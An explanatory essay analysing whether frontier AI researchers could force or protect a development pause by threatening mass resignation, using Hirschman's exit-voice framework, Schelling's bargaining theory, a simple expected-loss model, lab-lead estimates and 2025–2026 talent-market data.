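# Can AI Researchers Force or Protect a Pause by Threatening to Quit?

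## What exit, voice and a pause mean

A mass-resignation threat is a joint statement by an organisation's staff that they will quit unless management meets a specific demand. Doctors and nurses have made such threats over pay and conditions, and in November 2023 most of OpenAI's employees made one to get their chief executive back. Staff could in principle use the same threat to demand that a company pause its work on more capable AI. A pause here means a deliberate halt or delay in training more capable models, using them inside the company or releasing them, either for a stated time or until a stated condition holds. The relevant employers are the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. In late 2026 they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

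Suppose three hundred researchers at one of these companies sign a letter saying they will resign in two weeks unless the company pauses training of its next model until outside testers have cleared the last one. Meanwhile, recruiters from two rival companies are calling most of the people who signed.

Those phone calls make the threat to quit more credible but less likely to slow AI. A researcher with a good outside option (the best alternative to the present job, such as a rival's offer) loses little by quitting, so managers have reason to take the letter seriously. But if the three hundred do quit and spend the next year training models for rivals, their research effort has mostly moved to other developers, a shift called displacement. The staff's leverage, meaning the loss they can impose on their employer by leaving, may be large while their effect on the pace of AI is close to zero.

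### Exit, voice and loyalty

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who published *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* in 1970 with railways, schools and political parties in mind. He started from a firm whose product is getting worse for some avoidable reason, and asked how its managers would notice the fault and repair it. Customers can stop buying, which Hirschman called exit, or complain to the managers or anyone else who will listen, which he called voice. Members of a club or a party have the same two options. Exit is quiet and impersonal, and a manager sees it only as a fall in sales or membership. Voice can be anything from a grumble to a riot. It takes effort, and nobody knows beforehand how much it will achieve.

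Exit can't cure a firm's problems if every customer leaves at the first sign of trouble, because the firm would collapse before its managers could fix anything. Hirschman therefore thought that recovery needs some customers who react quickly and others who are slow to move. For the same reason, a threat to leave has an advantage over leaving, because managers hear the complaint while they still have their staff.

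Loyalty, in Hirschman's usage, is an attachment to the organisation that makes members put off leaving. While they stay, they have a motive to argue for change, and their arguments are more effective if managers know that loyalty has limits. The possibility of exit therefore makes people less likely to use voice, but makes voice more effective when they do. For example, a researcher with five job offers may leave without complaining, but if she does complain, managers can't ignore her as safely as they could a researcher with no other job to go to.

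Hirschman's example of the first effect was the Nigerian railways, which kept running badly even as lorries took their trade. The lorries even carried peanuts grown some eight hundred miles from the ports, a long, bulky haul on which a railway ought to win easily. Hirschman thought that competition had hindered improvement in this case, contrary to the textbook expectation. The lost revenue did not worry the railway's managers, because the public treasury covered their deficits. And the shippers who had moved to lorries would have made the most trouble if the train had been their only choice, so their departure left hardly anyone to complain.

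When a price rises, the customers who cared least for the product leave first. Hirschman argued that when quality falls, the people who care most about quality can be the first to leave, because they will pay extra for something better if it exists. As a state school declines, for example, the parents most anxious about education move their children to private schools, and the school loses the parents who would have fought hardest to improve it. Some managers may even be glad to see such people go. Hirschman described monopolists who welcome a little competition because it relieves them of their most demanding customers.

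The same reasoning applies to safety as to quality. The researchers who care most about caution are likely to be the first to find a reckless employer intolerable, and whenever one resigns alone, there is one fewer person to sign any future joint letter. An employer that meant to abandon a pause could therefore benefit from letting its worried researchers leave one at a time over the preceding year.

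The analogy is imperfect, though. The railway could replace its lost revenue from the treasury, but an AI company can't simply buy replacements for the scarce researchers it loses. Exit can also be public. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. Several colleagues who were still at Anthropic then endorsed his concerns. His exit seems to have prompted voice from people who had been silent, which did not happen when the peanut shippers switched to lorries.

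Hirschman also discussed another difference. A shipper who switches to lorries no longer has to deal with the railway, but some organisations produce things, good or bad, that affect even the people who leave. Hirschman thought that members of such an organisation may reasonably stay longer than they otherwise would, for fear of what it will do without them, or may leave and fight it from outside. A researcher who believes that her company's models endanger everyone is in this position, because resigning would end her part in the work without reducing the danger.

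### Why a costly threat invites disbelief

Hirschman explained why the possibility of exit gives voice its force. He said less about when managers should believe that people will leave. The standard starting point on that question is Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which applies the same few ideas to wage disputes, house sales and nuclear retaliation.

A threat is credible if its makers would carry it out after a refusal and the other side knows they would. Some threats only report what the speaker would do anyway. If a shopkeeper warns that he will match a competitor's price cut, the competitor has no reason to doubt him, because matching it is in the shopkeeper's interest. Other threats are to do something that hurts the person making them. Schelling's examples include bumping a car that will not give way and calling a costly strike for a few extra cents an hour. The union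 would rather not strike, even after a refusal, since by then the threat has failed and the strike is pure loss. Management can work this out, so it has grounds to call the bluff.

A resignation threat can be of either type, depending on who signs. A researcher who would rather work elsewhere than for an employer that refuses to pause is telling the company what she plans to do. Her colleague likes his team, would forfeit shares by leaving, and thinks the rivals are worse. He is in the union's position, because once the company has said no, resigning will only hurt him and will not bring the pause back.

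A researcher who signs a pledge to quit may mean it at the time and still not follow through. Schelling observes in his later book *Arms and Influence* that nations have made threats in earnest and then changed their minds when the time came to act. A researcher with a mortgage could easily do the same.

In Schelling's account, people can make a threat believable, even if it would be painful to carry out, by visibly making it harder for themselves to back down. His artificial example is a man who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 should he pay more than $16,000, he no longer has a reason to go higher, and the seller must take the lower price or lose the sale. However, the seller can pay the third party a little to cancel the bet. Real negotiators more often pledge their reputations. Union officials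 stir up their members before wage talks so that the officials could not settle for less even if they wanted to. For researchers, the nearest equivalent is to sign their threat to quit publicly, under their own names, so that staying on after a refusal would be embarrassing.

A threat to quit can work even if carrying it out would hurt the staff more than the employer. Schelling pointed out that a driver may get his way by threatening to smash an old car with a new one. Precision matters a great deal, because any loophole the other side can see weakens the threat, since both sides will want to use it when the time comes. On this view, "We will leave if the company behaves irresponsibly" is close to worthless, because everyone involved would have a motive to decide that the company's latest step was not quite irresponsible. A letter that names a training run and a date leaves less room for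 that kind of excuse.

If even a precise threat can only be carried out all at once, the other side can advance in small steps, none of them serious enough to trigger it. A company that had promised to stop training might allow a small experimental run, and then a slightly larger one for safety research. Probably few people would resign over the second run. Schelling's remedy, where the act allows it, is to divide the threat as well, with a modest penalty for each step. That is hard for people whose only penalty is to quit, since each of them can do it only once.

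Some threats also need a promise. In one of Schelling's examples, a player gets the result he wants only if he can commit both to punish one choice by the other player and to refrain from exploiting the alternative. The three hundred researchers are in a similar position, because their company gains little by pausing unless it expects them to stay afterwards. A very large offer from a rival makes their threat to leave credible, but it also makes their promise to stay less credible.

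### Forcing a pause and protecting one

Forcing a pause means making an employer begin one that it would not otherwise have begun, as the letter was meant to do. Protecting a pause means making an employer keep a pause, or a promise to pause, that it is tempted to drop.

Strategists make nearly the same distinction for states. The US Army War College's *How Much for the Pen*, a podcast episode on Schelling, separates deterrence from compulsion. Deterrence uses threats to keep someone from doing something, while compulsion uses them to make him do something or stop something he has already started. Protecting a pause that is under way is therefore deterrence, and forcing one is compulsion.

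Compelling is usually harder, largely because of timing. A demand for action needs a deadline. If the United States had told the Soviet Union in 1962 to remove its missiles from Cuba without setting a date, the Soviets could have kept talking until the missiles were ready to fire. An AI company can stall in the same way by setting up a committee and meeting with the signatories while the training run continues, and the run may finish before the talks do. Staff who are protecting a pause do not have to choose the moment, because they resign only if the employer breaks it.

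Staff trying to protect a promised pause can also point to the company's own promise. Managers who drop the pause must explain why to staff, and probably to the press, and any executives who favoured it can cite the likely resignations as a reason to keep it. None of this helps staff who want a pause that management never offered.

Forcing a pause and protecting one can overlap. Suppose a company promises to pause if its models cross a danger threshold, but keeps training after they cross it. Staff who then threaten to quit are protecting a promise, but they also have to make the company act, which brings trouble over deadlines. A vague promise makes this harder. Schelling noted that parties often have to write a bargain around something they can observe, even when they care about something else. Staff can't check whether a company has kept a promise to "slow down where appropriate". A halt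 to a particular training run is easier to check, at least for the people who would have to restart it.

### One company or the whole industry

A threat to resign puts pressure on one employer, but many of the researchers who want a slowdown do not want their employer to slow down alone. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others, and that they explicitly accepted that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. Management was not entirely opposed, either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the petition's wording.

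In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but when both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If two AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, a company that races takes the lead if its rival slows and avoids falling behind if its rival races. So both race, though both would prefer that neither did.

The prisoner's dilemma may not be the right model. The petition would make just as much sense if each company preferred to slow down *provided the others did too*, and raced only because it could not count on them. Game theorists call this an assurance game. In an assurance game, a believable commitment by one company to slow down makes the next more willing to follow, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it gives rivals a chance to overtake, and only outside enforcement changes the result. Companies may well differ on whether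 they would slow down if the others did, and managers within a company may disagree.

The three hundred letter-writers could succeed in two ways. They could win a pause at their own company, which would give it time to fix a particular fault in its models or security. Or they could help bring about a pause across the industry, which would require agreement among rivals and probably among governments. Axios described the fear among American companies and officials that slowing down alone would give the lead to China, where developers of freely downloadable models are catching up. A resignation threat at one company can lead to an industry-wide pause only indirectly, for instance if the company responds by lobbying for common rules.

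### Why these companies listen to their researchers

Most employers can survive the resignation of a few hundred people, but frontier AI developers rely on specialists they cannot easily replace to train better models. Curi described the most influential as a small cadre but gave no number. They are fewer than the petition's signatories, since not everyone employed by an AI company leads its training work. The best are in extremely short supply, and in 2025 companies bid the pay of a few into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

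History is also part of the reason. Several of the companies began as idealistic research laboratories where people expected to argue openly, and their researchers still criticise company strategy in public in ways few large firms would tolerate. One OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their top researchers.

This pressure shows some signs of working. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Researchers and other employees also claim to have helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's positions follow from what it sees in its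 own technology. Both explanations could be true, and people who lobbied for a change are not the most reliable judges of whether they caused it. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi read as a sign that the company's tolerance of dissent has limits.

All of these concessions were minor compared with a pause. A company can cancel a political donation in an afternoon, and backing a bill in Illinois does not delay its next model. Stopping a training run means leaving very expensive computers idle, or giving them less valuable work, while competitors continue.

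## When a threat to quit should move an employer

Managers who receive a letter like the one from the three hundred researchers can compare two costs. If they agree to the pause, they pay its cost for certain. If they refuse, they keep training, but some or all of the researchers may leave. A manager who cares only about the company's competitive position should concede when

p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the staff carry out the threat, L is what the company loses if they do, and C is the cost of the pause they demand. Multiplying p by L gives the expected loss from refusing, which is the average amount the company would lose if it could refuse the same threat many times.

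The condition assumes that the staff will stay if they get their pause. If fifty of them plan to join a rival whatever happens, L should not count them, because a concession would not keep them.

### Chance, loss and cost

Managers can't observe p, so they have to guess it from what they know about the people who signed. Good offers from elsewhere raise p, as do public signatures and a precise demand, for the reasons Schelling gave. It is lower for researchers who would forfeit shares by leaving or whose work visas depend on the job. Managers can also lower p, for instance by offering bonuses to the signatories they most want to keep.

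If the company refuses, usually some of the three hundred will resign, but not all. If a hundred leave, the company may lose much more than a third of L, because a few of them may be the only people who can keep a very large training run from failing. The formula treats the threat as all or nothing, so for a real letter, p × L is best read as the average loss over all possible numbers of resignations.

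L depends on how many people leave, how hard they are to replace and where they go. Anthropic listed a failure to retain key staff among the dangers it described when it filed to sell shares in October 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. L may also change as AI does more of the research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that autumn that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. A company in that position might manage with fewer researchers, but it might also depend more heavily on the few who direct the work.

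C depends on how long the pause lasts and what it stops. Delaying a release sets a company back less than halting all training, and a company can use a halt to prepare data or plan experiments, so it need not lose six months of lead in a six-month pause. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post about Anthropic, quotes one of the few public estimates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He had an obvious reason to stress the sacrifice, and Anthropic had delayed a release rather than halted a training run. Still, his estimate suggests that a company loses months of lead when it delays for months, though not quite a month for each month of delay.

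Suppose that managers measure every loss in months of lead over rivals, and that they would lose six months by pausing and nine if the researchers quit.

| Illustrative case | p | L | p × L | C | Employer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff are as likely to stay as to leave | 0.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 6 | Refuse |
| Staff will probably leave | 0.8 | 9 | 7.2 | 6 | Concede |
| Staff are as likely to stay as to leave, but ask for a shorter pause | 0.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 3 | Concede |

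If C is six and L is nine, the employer should concede once p exceeds two thirds. The letter-writers can raise p above that level by convincing managers that they will quit. They can also ask for less, as in the last row, where the same half-believed threat wins a three-month pause.

Protecting a pause is also usually easier than forcing one because the company saves less by breaking a pause that is already partly over. Four months into a six-month pause, breaking it would save only two months of cost, and staff who threaten to leave over the breach would need a p of just over 0.22. Their position is weakest in the first weeks, when the company could still save nearly the whole cost.

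### What rival offers do to the threat

If no other developer would hire the three hundred, few could afford to resign, so p might be 0.4. Their departure would slow their old company by, say, six months and speed up nobody else, so L would be six and the expected loss only 2.4 months.

If rivals offer jobs to all of the researchers, p might rise to 0.8. L would rise too, because the rivals would gain the researchers the company lost. If that gain is worth three months, L is nine months and the expected loss is 7.2 months. In this invented case, the offers triple the expected loss, which is enough to make the company concede when it would otherwise have refused.

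But if the threat fails and the staff quit, they mostly move to other AI companies, which cancels most of the effect on the frontier (the most capable AI anywhere). The industry loses little more than the weeks they need to settle into their new jobs.

If the employer concedes, nobody moves and none of this displacement happens. So threatening to leave can still be worthwhile even if large rival offers make leaving itself pointless. This affects p, because a researcher who only wants to slow AI has little reason to join a rival if her employer refuses, and managers who know this will doubt that she will carry out the threat she signed.

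### How far one company's pause can delay the frontier

Even a threat that works has a limited effect on the rest of the industry. Suppose the leading company would reach some level of capability in January, and the runner-up, which has no plans to pause, would reach it in April. If the leader pauses for six months, the world gets that capability in April, a delay of only three months. A two-month pause would delay it by two months. The delay can't exceed the gap between the company that pauses and the next one that keeps going, and if the pausing company was already behind, there is no delay.

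This assumes that the runner-up keeps its current pace. It might speed up if it hires the leader's impatient staff, or slow down if it relied on copying the leader or was racing only because the leader was.

Recent estimates suggest the gap is short. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said on 30 November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He gave these figures to explain why Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run by at least six weeks was substantial, and small gaps made the delay look more substantial.

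Independent measurements support the same conclusion, however. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Time in the lead is only a rough guide to the gap between companies, because a company can overtake its own model and may have better ones it has not released.

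On these figures, a six-month pause at the leading company alone would probably delay the frontier by three months at most, and perhaps by only a few weeks. If every American developer paused, the delay would be limited by how far behind the Chinese companies are. Epoch AI estimates that their models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, may be closer, since Epoch AI puts those models an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026.

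Staff who want to slow the frontier therefore gain nothing by asking their own company for a pause longer than the gap. If the gap is three months, a three-month pause delays the frontier as much as a six-month one. In the example, the shorter pause also halves C, so the employer should concede once p passes one third instead of two thirds. The extra three months would be worth demanding if the company needed them to fix its own models or security, or if there were a good chance that rivals would stop too.

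### Staff who would leave over a pause

Some researchers at the same company may want to keep building, and they may take a rival's offer if managers agree to the pause. If q is the chance of this and M is the resulting loss, the total loss from conceding, C, is the loss from the pause itself plus q × M. With q at 0.3 and M at five months, C rises from six months to 7.5, so a letter threatening an expected loss of 7.2 months, which would have succeeded before, now fails.

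Researchers can make this opposing threat without a letter and with hardly any courage. One who leaves because his company has stopped building is doing what he prefers, so in Schelling's terms his warning is easy to believe. He will also almost certainly go to a competitor, whereas some of the safety-minded researchers who quit might go to a university or take a year off. Job offers from rival companies therefore strengthen the threats of both camps.

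His reasons need not be selfish. Amodei (2026) mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone with a similar history might see each month of delay as a month of avoidable deaths. Amodei himself now wants to slow down, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

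The size of q probably depends on whom the company has hired. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits chose it for some responsible practice. If he is right, a company with a cautious reputation has fewer employees who would quit over a pause, and a pause might even make hiring easier, which would lower C. But candidates have a reason to tell an employer what it likes to hear. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worries that people may cite such practices to show that they fit Anthropic's culture. A chief executive who relied on what recruits said in interviews could badly underestimate how many employees would quit.

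### Why managers sometimes refuse a threat that staff mean

If both sides could work out p, L and C, no threat should ever end in resignations. The employer would concede whenever p × L exceeded C, and otherwise the staff would not make the threat. The same puzzle arises with strikes. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks compared the wage an employer would pay to avoid a strike of a given length with the wage workers would accept to avoid it. The longer the expected strike, the more the employer would pay and the lower the wage workers would accept, because their savings would run out. The wage at which the two meet is the best a skilful union can get by negotiation. Since both sides would do better to agree on that wage at once than after weeks of lost pay and output, Hicks blamed most strikes on faulty negotiation. He accepted that a union might also strike occasionally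 to keep employers believing that it could.

Later economists found a cause that doesn't require a blunder: each side knows something the other does not. Suppose the three hundred are determined to leave, but managers have seen angry letters before and think there is a 50% chance that this one is a bluff. Their p is 0.5, so they expect to lose 4.5 months of lead by refusing. A pause would lose them six, so they sensibly refuse. The staff then leave, the company loses nine months of lead, and the researchers have given up their jobs without getting the pause.

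Staff who are serious about quitting can show it by taking a step that bluffers would not take, such as giving notice that takes effect unless the company agrees. Insisting that they are serious isn't enough, because bluffers would insist too. Managers can't solve the problem by conceding to every threat, since that would encourage people with no intention of leaving to make one.

Managers also know more than most staff do about the company's finances and its real lead, and they have an incentive to exaggerate C. In a pay dispute, a strike can gradually reveal the state of a firm's finances, because a profitable firm loses more with each day of lost output and tends to settle early, while a struggling one holds out until the union lowers its demand. Resignations do this poorly because strikers can return on any day, but a researcher who has started work at a rival is hard to get back.

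Better information would not prevent every failure. *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents* models a union that decides in each period of a wage negotiation whether to strike. Both sides are rational and know everything relevant, yet some of the possible outcomes include several periods of strikes before a settlement. Such bargaining can have more than one stable outcome, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. At an AI company, managers and staff could similarly hold out if each side expected the other to give in next week, even if they agreed about every number in the formula.

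### Managers' own fears, reputation and the public

So far we have assumed that the employer cares only about its lead. A manager who shares the staff's fears will also weigh the safety he expects from a pause against the lead he would lose. This lowers his C, and if he values the safety more than the lead, he will pause without a threat. Anthropic's six-week delay seems to be an example. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted it, and he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

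Managers who agree with their staff about the danger may still resist a pause long enough to lose them the lead, though six weeks is well within a gap of a few months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's share filing as saying that slowing down has to happen across the industry, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research.

Reputation can be a reason to refuse a concession or to make one. An employer that gives way to one letter may expect another next year, perhaps about military contracts, which adds to C. But if it refuses and three hundred people leave over safety, customers and future recruits will hear about it, which adds to L. The staff's reputation is also at stake, because if they sign, are refused and stay, managers will assign a much lower p to their next letter.

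Public reaction is harder to quantify. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, so investors apparently didn't see it as a serious cost. This is weak evidence because, as Tech Trenches points out, index funds had to buy the shares that day and the company's October filing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Investors might also react differently to a six-month halt forced by staff.

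A mass resignation could also prompt the government to intervene. Anthropic warned in its filing that a serious safety incident at any frontier developer might provoke a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Hundreds of researchers quitting over safety might have a similar effect, and new rules would apply to the companies that had just hired them.

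## Whether researchers would leave: rival offers and Meta's 2025 hiring campaign

If a researcher who signed the letter from the three hundred quit, she would leave colleagues and a project she may have spent years on. She would also lose the shares and perhaps the visa that come with the job. A good enough offer from another employer could make up for much of that, and in summer 2025 Meta showed how high offers could go.

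### Meta's offers and who took them

When Meta began its hiring campaign, its Llama 4 model had been poorly received, senior staff had left, and OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were gaining ground, Reuters (2025) reported. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that labels training data, and put Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did much of the recruiting himself. Data Phoenix describes him messaging hundreds of researchers on WhatsApp and offering packages worth many millions of dollars. He also tried to buy the start-up Safe Superintelligence, and when that failed he hired one of its co-founders, Daniel Gross, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent*.

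Far fewer people moved than Zuckerberg had messaged, at least at first. The memo introducing the team listed seven recruits from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a hardware company, according to eWeek's *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*. They included Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Jack Rae, who had worked on Google's Gemini. The recruit from Anthropic, Joel Pobar, had previously spent more than a decade at Meta, according to The Decoder. Meta also hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had all worked in OpenAI's Zurich office, and Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's work on foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT).

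The size of Meta's offers is disputed. Sam Altman said on a podcast in June that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in yearly pay. He added that none of OpenAI's "best people" had accepted, as Shibu (2025) reported in *Meta Is Trying to Poach OpenAI Employees With 'Giant' $100 Million Offers*. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, called Altman dishonest, and Beyer wrote that the Zurich trio had received no such bonuses, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'*. Bosworth told Meta's employees that only a small number of leadership roles commanded a premium. Neither company was neutral, since Altman's account flattered the employees who had stayed, and Meta had reason to play down the offers because thousands of its existing staff might ask for the same money.

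*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites a Bloomberg report that Pang's package was worth $200 million over several years, more than Apple pays anyone except its chief executive. Fortune (2025) put the top packages at over $300 million across four years. Most researchers at Meta earned far less. A separate Fortune (2025) report gave a range of $305,000 to $581,000 a year for the company's research scientists, with a median of about $400,000, so Pang's reported package equals about 500 years of median pay.

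### How the other companies responded

OpenAI responded with money and appeals to loyalty. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the departures felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something. Altman predicted in a memo to staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", but Semafor reported that he also hinted at a pay review in the memo, and OpenAI then raised pay. Bosworth claimed that Altman was already matching Meta's offers one by one. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei refused to match them. According to OODA Loop, he said that doing so would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta happened not to have approached, and that his staff were staying anyway. Google said less in public, and its British staff already had contracts that delayed them from joining a rival.

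Matching a rival's offer works on a researcher who is leaving for money. It does much less for one who wants a training run stopped, because she can take the raise and still want it stopped, though the money may keep her from resigning. Companies tend to pay retention awards in shares that vest over several years, so a researcher who got one in 2025 has more to lose by resigning in 2026. Meta's campaign therefore probably made quitting more expensive for some of the people who turned Meta down.

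Andrew Tulloch spent 11 years at Meta before joining OpenAI and then co-founding Thinking Machines Lab. According to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Yang (2026) in *Meta's star AI researcher Andrew Tulloch announces his departure*, he refused a Meta package that could have reached $1.5 billion with top bonuses and a strong share price, then joined a few months later for an undisclosed sum. By September 2026 he was leaving again. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he had delayed his departure until Meta launched Muse, its new family of models and assistant. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, also citing the Journal, named Anthropic as his next employer.

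Tulloch could have worked at any company and had apparently decided to leave, but he still chose to finish the work first. The three hundred's letter asks people to walk out in the middle of a project, which is harder to do to one's colleagues than leaving once the work is done.

A Meta spokesman confirmed that two other newly hired researchers whose exits the press had reported, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal, had never started in the division's core laboratory. *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* reports that Chaya Nayak, a director of product management for generative AI, left for OpenAI.

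### What the money bought

Meta's models did improve. Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, scored 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index that May. The leader at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 160, which put Meta roughly four months behind at recent rates of progress. Yang's report calls Meta's recent models competitive, which few people said of Llama 4. It is hard to tell how much of this the recruits achieved, since Zuckerberg was also promising to invest hundreds of billions of dollars over the long term, presumably much of it in computers. But Meta's managers could reasonably conclude that paying to recruit researchers had helped, and other developers that fall behind may try the same thing.

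So only a few dozen of the signatories can expect extraordinary offers. Hiring all three hundred on Pang's reported terms would cost a rival $60 billion. At the median pay of a Meta research scientist, it would cost $120 million a year, which a frontier developer could easily afford. It would be harder to find managers, computers and useful work for three hundred new people in the same fortnight, which Meta never tried to do. The closest precedent is Microsoft's offer to take on OpenAI's staff in November 2023.

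Pang's move is also weak evidence about anyone's principles. It shows that a researcher will change companies for a very large sum, but the letter-writers would be changing companies because their employer refused to pause. The motives of those who stayed are just as unclear. Someone who turned down Meta may care about safety more than money, or may simply like OpenAI. Those who like OpenAI would have what Hirschman calls loyalty, which would make them slow to leave for any reason.

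### Start-ups as somewhere to go

Researchers who dislike all the large developers can join or found a start-up, and investors have been eager to fund them. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and it had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, again relaying the Journal, put its staff at about 20 in 2025, so it could not have taken in many leavers.

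A researcher who joined it would still be working towards more capable AI. The company planned to release nothing until it had built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field. In a joint statement with the chip maker NVIDIA in July 2026, Sutskever said that the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up" and that a big computer would let it do so. The statement describes the aim as AI that is both powerful and robustly aligned, which a safety-minded researcher might well prefer to her old employer's aim.

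People have come and gone faster at Thinking Machines Lab. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025 with about 20 former OpenAI employees. Five months later, before it had a product, it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. Murati held off Meta's recruiters that summer, but Tulloch left in the autumn, and in January 2026 she fired another co-founder, Barret Zoph. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* describes two researchers quitting by Slack message while she was still telling the staff about the firing. Five people left that week, four of them for OpenAI.

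By April, Meta had hired at least seven members of Thinking Machines' founding team, according to Tech Times' *Meta Raids $12B AI Startup Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), though the startup had still grown to around 130 employees. Luke Metz, one of the two who resigned by Slack, had left OpenAI to co-found Thinking Machines and then returned to OpenAI. In August he moved to Meta (Fried, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, 2026). Zoph went to Google the same month.

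Staff turnover did not put investors off Thinking Machines. In March 2026, NVIDIA made what both companies called a significant investment, and Thinking Machines agreed to install at least a gigawatt of NVIDIA's chips. That is about enough power for San Francisco, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief's Startup*. In September, Dina's *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (2026) relayed a report of talks over a further $5 billion to $6 billion. By November, the plan was a $5 billion round at a possible valuation of $40 billion, even though a third of the team had left, according to Statsenko's *Startup of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati prepares to raise $5 billion*.

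New startups gave researchers more places to go in 2026. David Silver, who led Google DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence in London. AMI Labs, the company Yann LeCun started after leaving Meta, announced about $1 billion in funding in March. Rzeczpospolita's *The great escape from Big Tech* mentions unofficial reports of a similar sum for Recursive Superintelligence, a project of another former DeepMind researcher. In August Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to found Discovery Loop. Tom Hurd, founder of the research firm Zeki Data, describes people setting up their own companies and "bringing some of their friends with them" in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026).

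The groups that have moved together so far are small. Dean left with three others, the Zurich group had three people, and Murati took about twenty. Moves of this size are common enough that managers should expect them, particularly if a few respected signatories decide to found a company. A start-up could take hundreds only if it already had the money and computers, which a safety-minded group might need months to get.

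Some people who leave over safety don't want any of these jobs. Joe Benton and Josh Engels, who left Anthropic and Google in September 2026 after raising concerns about increasingly capable systems, went into independent safety research, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). Rivals' offers hardly matter to people like them, who need enough savings or grant money to live on. Their leaving causes little or no displacement.

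### How often researchers change employers

The newest figures come from Hurd's firm, Zeki Data, which used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. The count excluded managers, interns and non-technical staff, and may have missed some people in the roles it covered. Nolan reports that of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, a total of 60% to three competitors.

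Zeki also found that in the spring of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. The table shows the recent ratios of hires to departures alongside an older measure from SignalFire, a venture capital firm whose database follows more than 650 million professionals. SignalFire's two-year retention rate covers employees who joined at least two years earlier and is the share who were still there at the end of their second year, according to Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025).

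| Company | Hires per leaver (Zeki Data) | Two-year retention (SignalFire, May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% |

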